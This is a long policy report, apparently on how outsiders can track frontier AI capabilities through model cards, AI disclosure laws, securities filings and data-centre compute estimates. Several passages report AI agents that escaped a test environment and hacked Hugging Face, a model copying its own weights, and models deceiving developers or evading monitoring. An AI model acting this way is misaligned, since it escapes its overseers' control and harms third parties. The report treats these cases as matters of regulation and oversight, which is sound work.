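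Mamirov and colleagues found that about 65% of the cards included something on safety evaluation, and about 60% covered bias and fairness. Only interpretability, which concerns how a model arrives at its outputs, was much lower, at about 20%. Most of their figures are therefore above 50%, although they write that safety-critical categories often fall below that level. Their stronger finding is that cards often mentioned safety topics without giving any detail.

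They also scored 50 models on 23 items, using three language models that voted on how complete the public documentation was. The scored models lost the most points on deception (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these items is worth four points per model, or 200 in total, so the models lost between 58% and 74% of the available points. Some of these gaps may be harmless, because the sample included vision models, and developers have little reason to discuss deception in a card for an image classifier. The ranking of the gaps also depends on how many points each item is worth. Results from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, are worth one point per model, so the 50 models could lose at most 50 points on that item.

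Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies instead of individual cards. The 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including training data, computing power and the effects of models after release. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had added harder questions and assessed companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, which may explain part of the drop.

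xAI scores very differently in the two studies. Mamirov and colleagues put it among the best documented developers, at about 80%, while the 2025 index gave it 14, the joint lowest score. The gap partly reflects what each study covers. The Atlas gives 45% of its weight to safety evaluation and critical risks, whereas the index focuses much more on how companies build models and what happens after release. A developer can therefore look open or secretive depending on which topics the researchers think matter.

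*The novelty exposed*, the November 2026 study, found that only eight of 40 reports on open-weight models included a third-party evaluation. It sampled the reports at random, stratified by year, from 64 eligible ones linked in Hugging Face's documentation. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol coded each report separately, and xAI's Grok 4.7 resolved their disagreements. A script checked that every quotation the models relied on appeared in the report, but no person had checked the coding.

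The sample contains most of the eligible reports, so chance is unlikely to have thrown the result far off for that group. The result is a worse guide to current practice, because only 12 of the 40 reports date from 2025 or 2026. The study also excluded 80 model designs whose documentation linked to no paper, and these are probably the least well documented. Of the 40 reports, 29 gave the amount of text used in training and 12 gave the computing power, but only one gave both figures and a usable description of the data mixture. Missing third-party tests matter less for open-weight models than for closed ones, because outsiders can still test open-weight models after release.

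### Reasons for withholding detail, and two proposed standards

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. Precise details of how a model helps with a biological weapon could guide someone trying to build one, and precise details of a monitoring system could help an intruder or an AI agent evade it. Companies also want to protect trade secrets. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave both commercial and safety reasons for the redactions in METR's November report. He wrote that details of what was speeding up the company's research were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

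The safety argument is plausible, but it supports the same redactions as the commercial one, so outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted. Neither reason justifies every omission, because a company can usually give the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the score that would have changed its conclusion without helping a competitor or an attacker.

STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025 for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, focuses on details of this kind. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under STREAM, a developer should explain which threat a test represents, how it built and graded the test, how hard it tried to elicit the model's best performance, how human experts or other baselines did, and how the results led to its conclusion. For a decision like the one on CB-2,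 readers could then see which weaknesses the developer counted as disqualifying and what performance would have removed them.

Audit Cards, which Staufer and colleagues also proposed in 2025, would state who the evaluators were, what they covered, what methods and access they had, what protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work. Staufer and colleagues found that most existing evaluation reports left out important parts of this information, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access to the model. METR's summary for Opus 5.5 already includes some of it: METR was unpaid and drafted the text, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version.

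Both standards need developers to cooperate, and a report could follow either and still reach a bad conclusion. *The novelty exposed* suggests that companies take the easier step of naming the details they will not publish. Readers could then allow for missing computing figures, for example, instead of having to guess whether the company kept them secret or never thought them relevant.

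## What must developers file under AI laws, and who can read it?

AI laws now require developers of the most advanced models to publish some information about risk and to send regulators more in confidence. California has required both since January 2026, and the EU has been able to enforce its rules since August. The filings likely to reveal the most, such as assessments of models that a company uses only internally, go to a few officials. The public gets summaries, which the leading developers were mostly publishing already in their system cards. By December 2026, the European Commission had sent developers several rounds of questions but had not fined any.

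A single law can require both a public report and a confidential one, so the table lists the main filings separately.

| Law and filing | Who is covered | What they must report | Deadline | Reader | Public access | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53: transparency report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations ("frontier developers") | Intended uses and restrictions; those with revenue above $500 million ("large") add summaries of risk assessments | At or before release | Anyone | Yes, apart from redactions | $1 million per violation (large developers) |
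| California SB 53: internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | None | As above |
| California SB 53: incident report | All frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | As above |
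| EU AI Act and Code of Practice: Model Report | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards, reasons for release | By release, with a short extension in some cases | AI Office | A summary, under some conditions | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice: incident report | As above | Serious incidents and corrective measures | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None required | As above |
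| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Registration, safety framework, transparency reports, critical incidents | Registration by 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | State regulator | Frameworks and transparency reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China's generative-AI rules | Public services that could influence public opinion | Security assessment and details of the algorithm | Before launch | Cyberspace Administration of China | List of registered services | Suspension of the service |

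### California: a public report and a confidential one

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

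When a large developer releases a model, SB 53 requires it to summarise its assessments of these risks, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough to comply. The law does not require the details that readers need to judge a result, such as the harness, the number of attempts or the score that would have changed the developer's conclusion. A few sentences could therefore satisfy it, but a large developer can no longer release a model without any such report.

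The law also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it generally has to keep the original for five years and describe what kind of information it removed and why. *The novelty exposed* similarly suggests that companies name the details they withhold.

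Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. These disclosures could help an analyst spot changes like the one Anthropic made to its CB-2 threshold.

Developers must publish a transparency report on a model only if they "deploy" it, which means making it available to a third party for something other than mainly developing or evaluating it. A company could therefore use a powerful model in its own research for a year without publishing a report on it. But it must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

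These summaries are due every three months by default, so an assessment made just after one filing could take almost three months to reach the state. The developer can set a different schedule if it is reasonable and the developer informs the office in writing. The duty applies to "any assessment", so its value depends on how often and how well the company assesses its internal models. The published framework must describe the company's approach to those risks, but the law does not require any particular test.

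Developers file these summaries and their incident reports through a confidential portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes. Members of the public can report incidents there too. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

### What counts as an incident in California?

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts, which on a natural reading means harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour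 and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

One of the best-known incidents of 2026 may not meet this definition. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if it fell into the deception category. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that an agent escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that supplied the test environment with packages. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that counts as deception directed at OpenAI.

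### Who can read the California reports?

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employee reports from California's Public Records Act, which ordinarily lets people request documents from state agencies. The legislature said disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The codified text on Counsel Stack also restricts internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The office or the Attorney General may pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. That provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries, so they are the most closely held of the three.

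From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) says the office must publish this report, but the statute only requires the office to send it to the legislature and the governor. The Attorney General will produce a similar report on disclosures by employees. Neither report has to cover the internal-use summaries, so the public may never even learn how many the state received.

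The annual figures will be hard to interpret because they cover few companies and use a narrow definition. For example, the first report might give four incidents and the next eight. If the underlying rate had not changed and incidents occurred independently, a total of 12 would split at least that unevenly between two equal periods 39% of the time. An increase that was not due to chance might still come from wider use of AI, better detection or a new reading of the definition. A report of zero would be just as ambiguous, because a company might have had several serious escapes that it was not obliged to report.

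The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, by filing a civil lawsuit. Court records are normally public, so an outsider would probably learn about a contested violation from the lawsuit before it appeared in an annual summary.

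### What the EU receives and what it requires companies to publish

The EU asks for more detail than California, but most of it goes only to the AI Office. Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can request, and publish a summary of their training data. They submit documents through EU SEND, a platform that the Commission says ensures confidentiality.

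The Act describes these duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, gives companies a detailed way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission reports that most of the developers concerned have signed. A company that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies.

Signatories write a Safety and Security Model Report for each model with systemic risk. The report must describe the model's capabilities, the risks the company considered, its evaluations and safeguards, its reasons for deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An expert could use those samples to check for faulty grading, though five would reveal common faults and could easily miss rare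 ones. A fault that affects a tenth of the outputs would be absent from all five samples 59% of the time.

The Code requires companies to publish only a summary of these reports, and only if and to the extent that this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must describe the risk assessment and safeguards at a high level, but the company may remove information that would weaken its security or reveal sensitive commercial details. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. The company makes the first judgement about whether publication is necessary, so a Model Report may exist even if no summary has been published.

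California's rule is simpler, because a large developer must publish a summary with every new model. A company that releases the same model in California and the EU must publish at least that summary and give the EU regulator more information.

The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for these reports, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights elsewhere.

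### The first information requests

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. The best-supported date is Monday 24 August, which Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the AI Office, gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, also placed the requests in that week. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be the date of the first requests because Euractiv had covered them three days earlier.

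The requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The requests also covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that these questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

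The number of recipients is unclear because sources differ on what the figure of more than 30 companies covers. Euractiv and Mondaq apply it to the copyright questions alone. A Commission spokesman, quoted in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, used it for both areas together and declined to name the companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

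Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess their compliance, according to Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

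Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company can be fined under the Act for ignoring a request about a general-purpose model, while Euractiv reports that the Commission sends a second request before it can impose a fine. Under both accounts, an incorrect or misleading answer can lead to a fine. For a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the 3% maximum would be €600 million, far more than California could impose for a single violation.

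### Later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission learned of some incidents from the companies and of others from the press. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes officials who confirmed at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their hacking incidents before the public knew. By November, Virkkunen was less satisfied. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, partly because companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

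Virkkunen announced that the Commission had therefore sent both companies more questions on Friday, 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, dates the Commission's questions about the incidents to October. Those may have been an earlier round, since she made clear that the November questions followed previous ones. Her statement is the better evidence for the November date because it is public and dated.

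According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, how they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If the incident reports had been complete, the Commission could have counted the incidents itself instead of asking for the number.

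A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Whether this broke the law depends on how serious the incident was, and the Act is not entirely clear about the threshold. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face attack but that future incidents may fall outside the rule.

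Experts and a Commission official also disagree about whether the Act applies to a model that is still in testing. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that, because of this exemption, experts think the Act does not apply to these incidents. The official argued that it can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. This matters for monitoring because developers may use their most capable models internally for months before release. If the exemption covers everything that happens in that period, the AI Office has a weaker basis for demanding reports on it.

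Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. The Commission said publicly that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings would be a significant step, but not a finding that either company had broken the law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reports that large developers must register with the state by then through a new portal. They must also publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. Earlier reports give officials more time to respond, but a company may know much less about an incident after three days than after 15. An analyst with access to both states' reports on the same incident should therefore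 expect them to differ.

A new state body, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, will supervise the companies. It will review their frameworks with a research centre at Binghamton University, which will also evaluate advanced AI systems independently. Those evaluations could make New York's regulator less dependent on what companies write about themselves, if the centre gets enough access to their models.

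Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its requirements resemble California's, but it also requires annual independent audits of developers from 2028. An audit can establish whether a company followed its own framework, which neither a transparency report nor the framework itself can prove. The audit's value will depend on the auditor's access and independence. Neither state's law is in force in December 2026, so neither has produced incident reports or penalties.

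### China's registration lists

China has the longest public list of AI filings, but the list contains almost no information about capability. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register before offering the Chinese public a generative-AI service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, publishes lists of the registered services and had registered 346 by the end of March 2025.

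Each entry gives the name of the service or model, the company, its province and the registration date, but no test scores. The assessment behind the entry mainly concerns what content the service will produce. Under the accompanying technical standard, a company tests its service with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The service must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A weak model with good filters could pass this test even if a much stronger model failed it.

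The number of entries measures how many products companies have brought to market, and it could double without any improvement in the best Chinese model. Companies do not need to register models they use only internally, so the lists omit the models that are also hardest to see elsewhere. For capability monitoring, the lists are mainly useful for establishing dates, because a registration shows that a named service existed by then. Finding out what the underlying model can do still requires benchmarks or independent tests, such as CAISI and AISI's examination of Kimi K3.

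### How much would the filings tell an outside analyst?

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a company's newest model can break into a defended network without human help. The company uses the model internally but has not released it. Some of the three kinds of information that companies file would help much more than others.

Capability findings address the question most directly. If the company has tested the model's hacking skills, its internal-use summary for California may contain the answer, but the analyst cannot read it. Once the company releases the model, the analyst will get at least a public summary of the risk assessment. If that summary gives only the company's conclusion, the analyst will have to trust the company's choice of tests and how it elicited the model's capabilities. The EU's Model Report should contain enough evidence to question that conclusion, but only the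 AI Office is certain to see the report.

Descriptions of process are easier to get because California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. A framework doesn't show whether a particular model can break into a network, but it helps readers interpret other evidence. For example, readers need to know how OpenAI defines "Critical" to understand the statement that GPT-6.2 Astra meets that threshold.

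An incident notice reporting that a model broke into a real company's network would be stronger evidence than any simulation that the model can do this, at least against that network. But the notices are confidential, so an analyst would probably have to learn about the break-in from the victim, the press or a voluntary disclosure. The lack of a notice is very weak evidence that the model lacks the skill. The developer may never have given it the opportunity, may not have detected a break-in, or may have decided that the break-in did not meet the legal definition of an incident.

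A regulator with access to all three could check whether the company had assessed the model in the incident as incapable of such an attack, and then whether the company had followed its framework. If the assessment was wrong, the regulator would have reason to doubt the company's other assessments that used the same tests. An outsider could do this only if the incident became public and the model's assessment had been published.

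### Does confidentiality produce better reports?

The argument for confidentiality is that companies can tell a regulator details they could not safely publish, such as exactly how a model got out of a test environment. A company may also be more candid about a near miss if its competitors and customers will not read the report.

This argument is persuasive for technical details, and the EU's Model Reports show how much more a law can require when the recipient is a regulator. But it is hard to establish that companies report more fully in private, because outsiders can't compare the confidential reports with the public ones. Virkkunen's complaint is some evidence that confidential reports can be incomplete too. It doesn't show that publication would have worked better, since a company that doesn't know what its agents have done can't report it to anyone. Publication requirements have also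 had poor results. According to Euractiv, many developers provided little or no information in the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires them to publish.

Critics object that a confidential report is still the company's own account. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to become able to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results. Until it can, a confidential filing may be more detailed than a system card but not much more reliable.

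Verifying what developers file takes staff. The AI Office has more than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain favours stronger enforcement, so its estimate may be high. Still, the unit has to assess long technical reports from several companies that release new models every few months, and checking a single evaluation properly can mean running it again.

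A regulator could address part of the public's objection without publishing anything dangerous. It could list which companies had filed a report, when, and for how many models, much as China's regulator lists registered services. Outsiders still couldn't check the contents, but they could see whether a company had filed anything about its internal models in the months before a major release. Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires such a list.

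## What do securities filings, permits and spending figures reveal?

Securities filings, permits and spending figures reveal how much computing power a developer has or expects to have. Computing power limits how large a model the developer can train and how many copies it can run, but little can be inferred from it about what any model can do. These records are useful because they were not produced to advertise a model. A company that misleads investors about its debts can be taken to court, and a data centre large enough to train a leading model is hard to hide from satellites.

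Securities filings, permits and spending figures are indirect evidence of AI capabilities. A company can buy chips and spend months training a model on them, but the new model may not be more capable than the last one. The company can also spend the money on serving customers instead of training.

### What companies must tell investors

A company listed in the United States files annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and usually has four business days to report certain major events. A company that wants to list files a registration statement, Form S-1, which contains the prospectus for investors. The form must describe the company's business, finances and main risks, and include anything else a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Investors can sue over a material misstatement in an S-1, and the company may be liable even if the mistake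 was innocent.

A dangerous capability that doesn't affect the share price can fall outside these rules. For instance, the four-day rule for cybersecurity incidents concerns a company's own systems, so an AI agent that breaks into someone else's network might not trigger it.

Anthropic submitted a draft S-1 confidentially on 1 June 2026, published a version on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. OpenAI also submitted a confidential draft in June, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has ruled out a listing in 2026. Investors therefore have a prospectus only from Anthropic.

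Anthropic's prospectus contains many warnings about capabilities and few findings. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that the company cannot guarantee it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. That last admission is relevant to the threshold decisions in its system cards, but it does not indicate how often the company expects to be wrong.

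Risk warnings in securities filings are weak evidence that a risk is likely, because companies list remote possibilities to protect themselves from lawsuits. The length of the list is not much better evidence. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 15,600 in Meta's. But Meta filed in 2012, and the quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus.

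Statements that go against a company's commercial interest deserve more weight. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, Anthropic warns that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. But the warning is a forecast, and it may also make the company look responsible.

### A threshold that moved in eight days

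The most informative part of the filing may be a change between two versions. In the 2 November version, Anthropic warned that it might be approaching the threshold in its safety framework for AI dramatically accelerating progress. In the 10 November version, Anthropic treated the threshold as already reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian article relaying a Gizmodo report.

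Anthropic's September system card for Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of the pace of development. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration came out on 5 November, between the two versions of the filing. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Playtech explains that the threshold applies when Anthropic observes or anticipates a doubling, so the new wording could reflect an expectation about future models.

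A company selling shares has a strong reason to correct an outdated prospectus, because buyers can sue over what it contained when they bought. It has no such reason to revise an old system card, so comparing successive versions of a prospectus may reveal a change in the company's views before the next system card does.

### Penalties for false claims about AI

US authorities have punished false claims about AI, mostly in simple cases. In March 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had misrepresented their use of AI. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about software that took drive-through orders, most of which needed human help. That April, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming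 that AI completed purchases when workers abroad were making them by hand.

In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, brought a case against Workado for advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission cited independent testing that showed 53% accuracy on general text.

All of these companies allegedly exaggerated what their products did, and investigators could check the claims against fairly plain facts. None of the cases concerned a leading developer or a judgement such as whether a model falls below a biological-weapons threshold. The cases are good evidence that inventing a capability is risky, but they give little reason to think the law would catch a developer who understated one.

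### Reading the spending figures

A large loss in a filing can reveal little about spending on computing. Anthropic reported a net loss of about $81 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other instruments that the company had issued to raise money, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. These changes increased the loss because Anthropic's shares had become more valuable.

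Commitments to buy computing are more relevant, but sources give very different totals:

- Hürriyet Daily News gives at least $417 billion since late 2025, and notes that cancellable and planned contracts could nearly double it.
- The Wall Street Journal's figure is about $450 billion, mostly non-cancellable.
- Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* takes $895.4 billion from the revised prospectus, which covers purchase commitments and leases as of 30 September.

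These figures differ mainly in which contracts they include. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, which is the most useful figure for near-term monitoring. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, so it has committed to pay more than nine times as much over the coming year. Its computing power may not grow by the same factor, because prices change and some payments may be for capacity that arrives later.

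Suppliers' filings can reveal a customer's spending too. capefearadvisors found in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that SpaceX's prospectus records an agreement with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month. Google and Amazon have larger deals with Anthropic, but their filings include those deals only within bigger totals. Anthropic's own prospectus gives the amounts, with commitments of $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon.

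Anthropic's prospectus also shows how quickly such arrangements can grow. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes its passage on SpaceX's AI business, which says "we agreed to spend an aggregate of up to $120.5 billion". Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, in December 2026, which is two and a half times the monthly amount in SpaceX's prospectus.

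Revenue is evidence that customers find the models useful, but many other things affect it. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 145% in the second. thezvi attributes the slowdown to stronger competition from OpenAI, disappointing Claude models, problems with data retention and possibly the season, so it is weak evidence that progress in capability slowed as sharply. Hürriyet Daily News reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the quarter's revenue. Customers evidently move to new models, though some may do so because the supplier changes the default.

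### Measuring a data centre from above

Satellite images and permits let outsiders check what companies claim to have built. Epoch AI finds large sites through news reports, permits and company statements, then studies satellite images taken over several months. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and at large sites much of the cooling equipment has to be outside. Epoch identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and estimates how much heat they can remove. This gives a rough limit on how much computing equipment can run there. Permits for generators and electrical connections provide a second check.

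Satellite images can help check developers' claims about data centres such as Colossus 2, which xAI (now part of SpaceX) built in Memphis. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that it was the world's first gigawatt training cluster, but Epoch estimated from satellite images that it had enough cooling for only about 350 megawatts. By September, Epoch's estimate had reached about 946 megawatts, close to what Musk had announced eight months earlier. That figure is less precise than it looks, because cooling capacity varies with the weather and the type of equipment, and some of the units may not yet be in use.

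Permits alone can be misleading. xAI applied for permission to run 15 gas turbines at its first Memphis site, but in spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial photographs showing 35 there.

Images and permits don't show who is using the computers. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic, so an analyst who assumed that all of SpaceX's data centres were used for its own Grok models would overestimate SpaceX's computing power and underestimate Anthropic's.

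### From chips to training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A simple formula estimates it:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data and for each other, and because hardware fails.

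Suppose that each chip in Colossus 2, with its share of the networking and cooling, needs 2 kilowatts. The site could then run about 470,000 chips. A recent Nvidia chip can perform roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. With 35% utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the calculation is:

470,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations

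Other plausible values for utilisation and training time change the answer a great deal. The table gives the results in units of 10²⁷ operations:

| Utilisation | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 35% | 1.1 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

The highest figure is 15 times the lowest. The range widens to a factor of 120 if we allow for the possibilities that the developer uses only a quarter of the site and that it doubles the chips' peak speed by using 8-bit arithmetic. Even so, all nine results are at least six times California's 10²⁶ threshold, so a developer that trained one model on the whole site for a month would almost certainly cross it.

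The same figures provide a check on the spending records. If Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month paid for 470,000 chips running continuously, each chip would cost about $9 an hour. At $3 an hour, the money would rent 1.4 million chips, which would need about three times the power of Colossus 2. An analyst who knew the hourly price could estimate how much capacity to look for at SpaceX's other sites.

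No reliable public figure appears to exist for the training compute of the leading closed models of 2026. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not normally disclose it, and outsiders rarely know how many chips a company used for one model or for how long. An estimate for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 based on total spending or data centre size would be closer to an upper limit than a measurement.

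### Does more compute mean a more capable model?

Ranking models by training compute can put them in the wrong order of capability, as it does with GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. Epoch judged that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Yet OpenAI reported a GPQA Diamond score of 85.7% for GPT-5 and 71.4% for GPT-4.5.

Epoch attributes this to a change in how OpenAI used its compute. OpenAI built GPT-4.5 with a very large amount of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. It then found that it could gain more from additional reasoning training, which it could apply to a smaller model. Epoch's judgement is an estimate, since OpenAI published neither figure, but the gap in scores shows how much a better method can achieve.

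The fall in training compute for OpenAI's flagship model is weaker evidence against using compute as a guide over several years. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, once it had more chips and had used up the easiest gains from reasoning. OpenAI's total computing power also kept growing even as the flagship's training compute fell. Epoch estimated that most of the company's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work rather than the final training runs of released models. A developer's total compute may therefore be a better leading indicator than the size of any one run, because it finds methods like those behind GPT-5 through experiments.

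These records can give months of warning that a developer will be able to train a much larger model or run many more copies of an existing one. For example, if Anthropic gets all its SpaceX capacity in December and starts a three-month training run in January, a new model could be ready for testing in April 2027. Regulators could arrange testers and secure facilities in advance, but they would not know which skills to test first or whether Anthropic had used the capacity to serve customers instead. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", as Financial Express reports.

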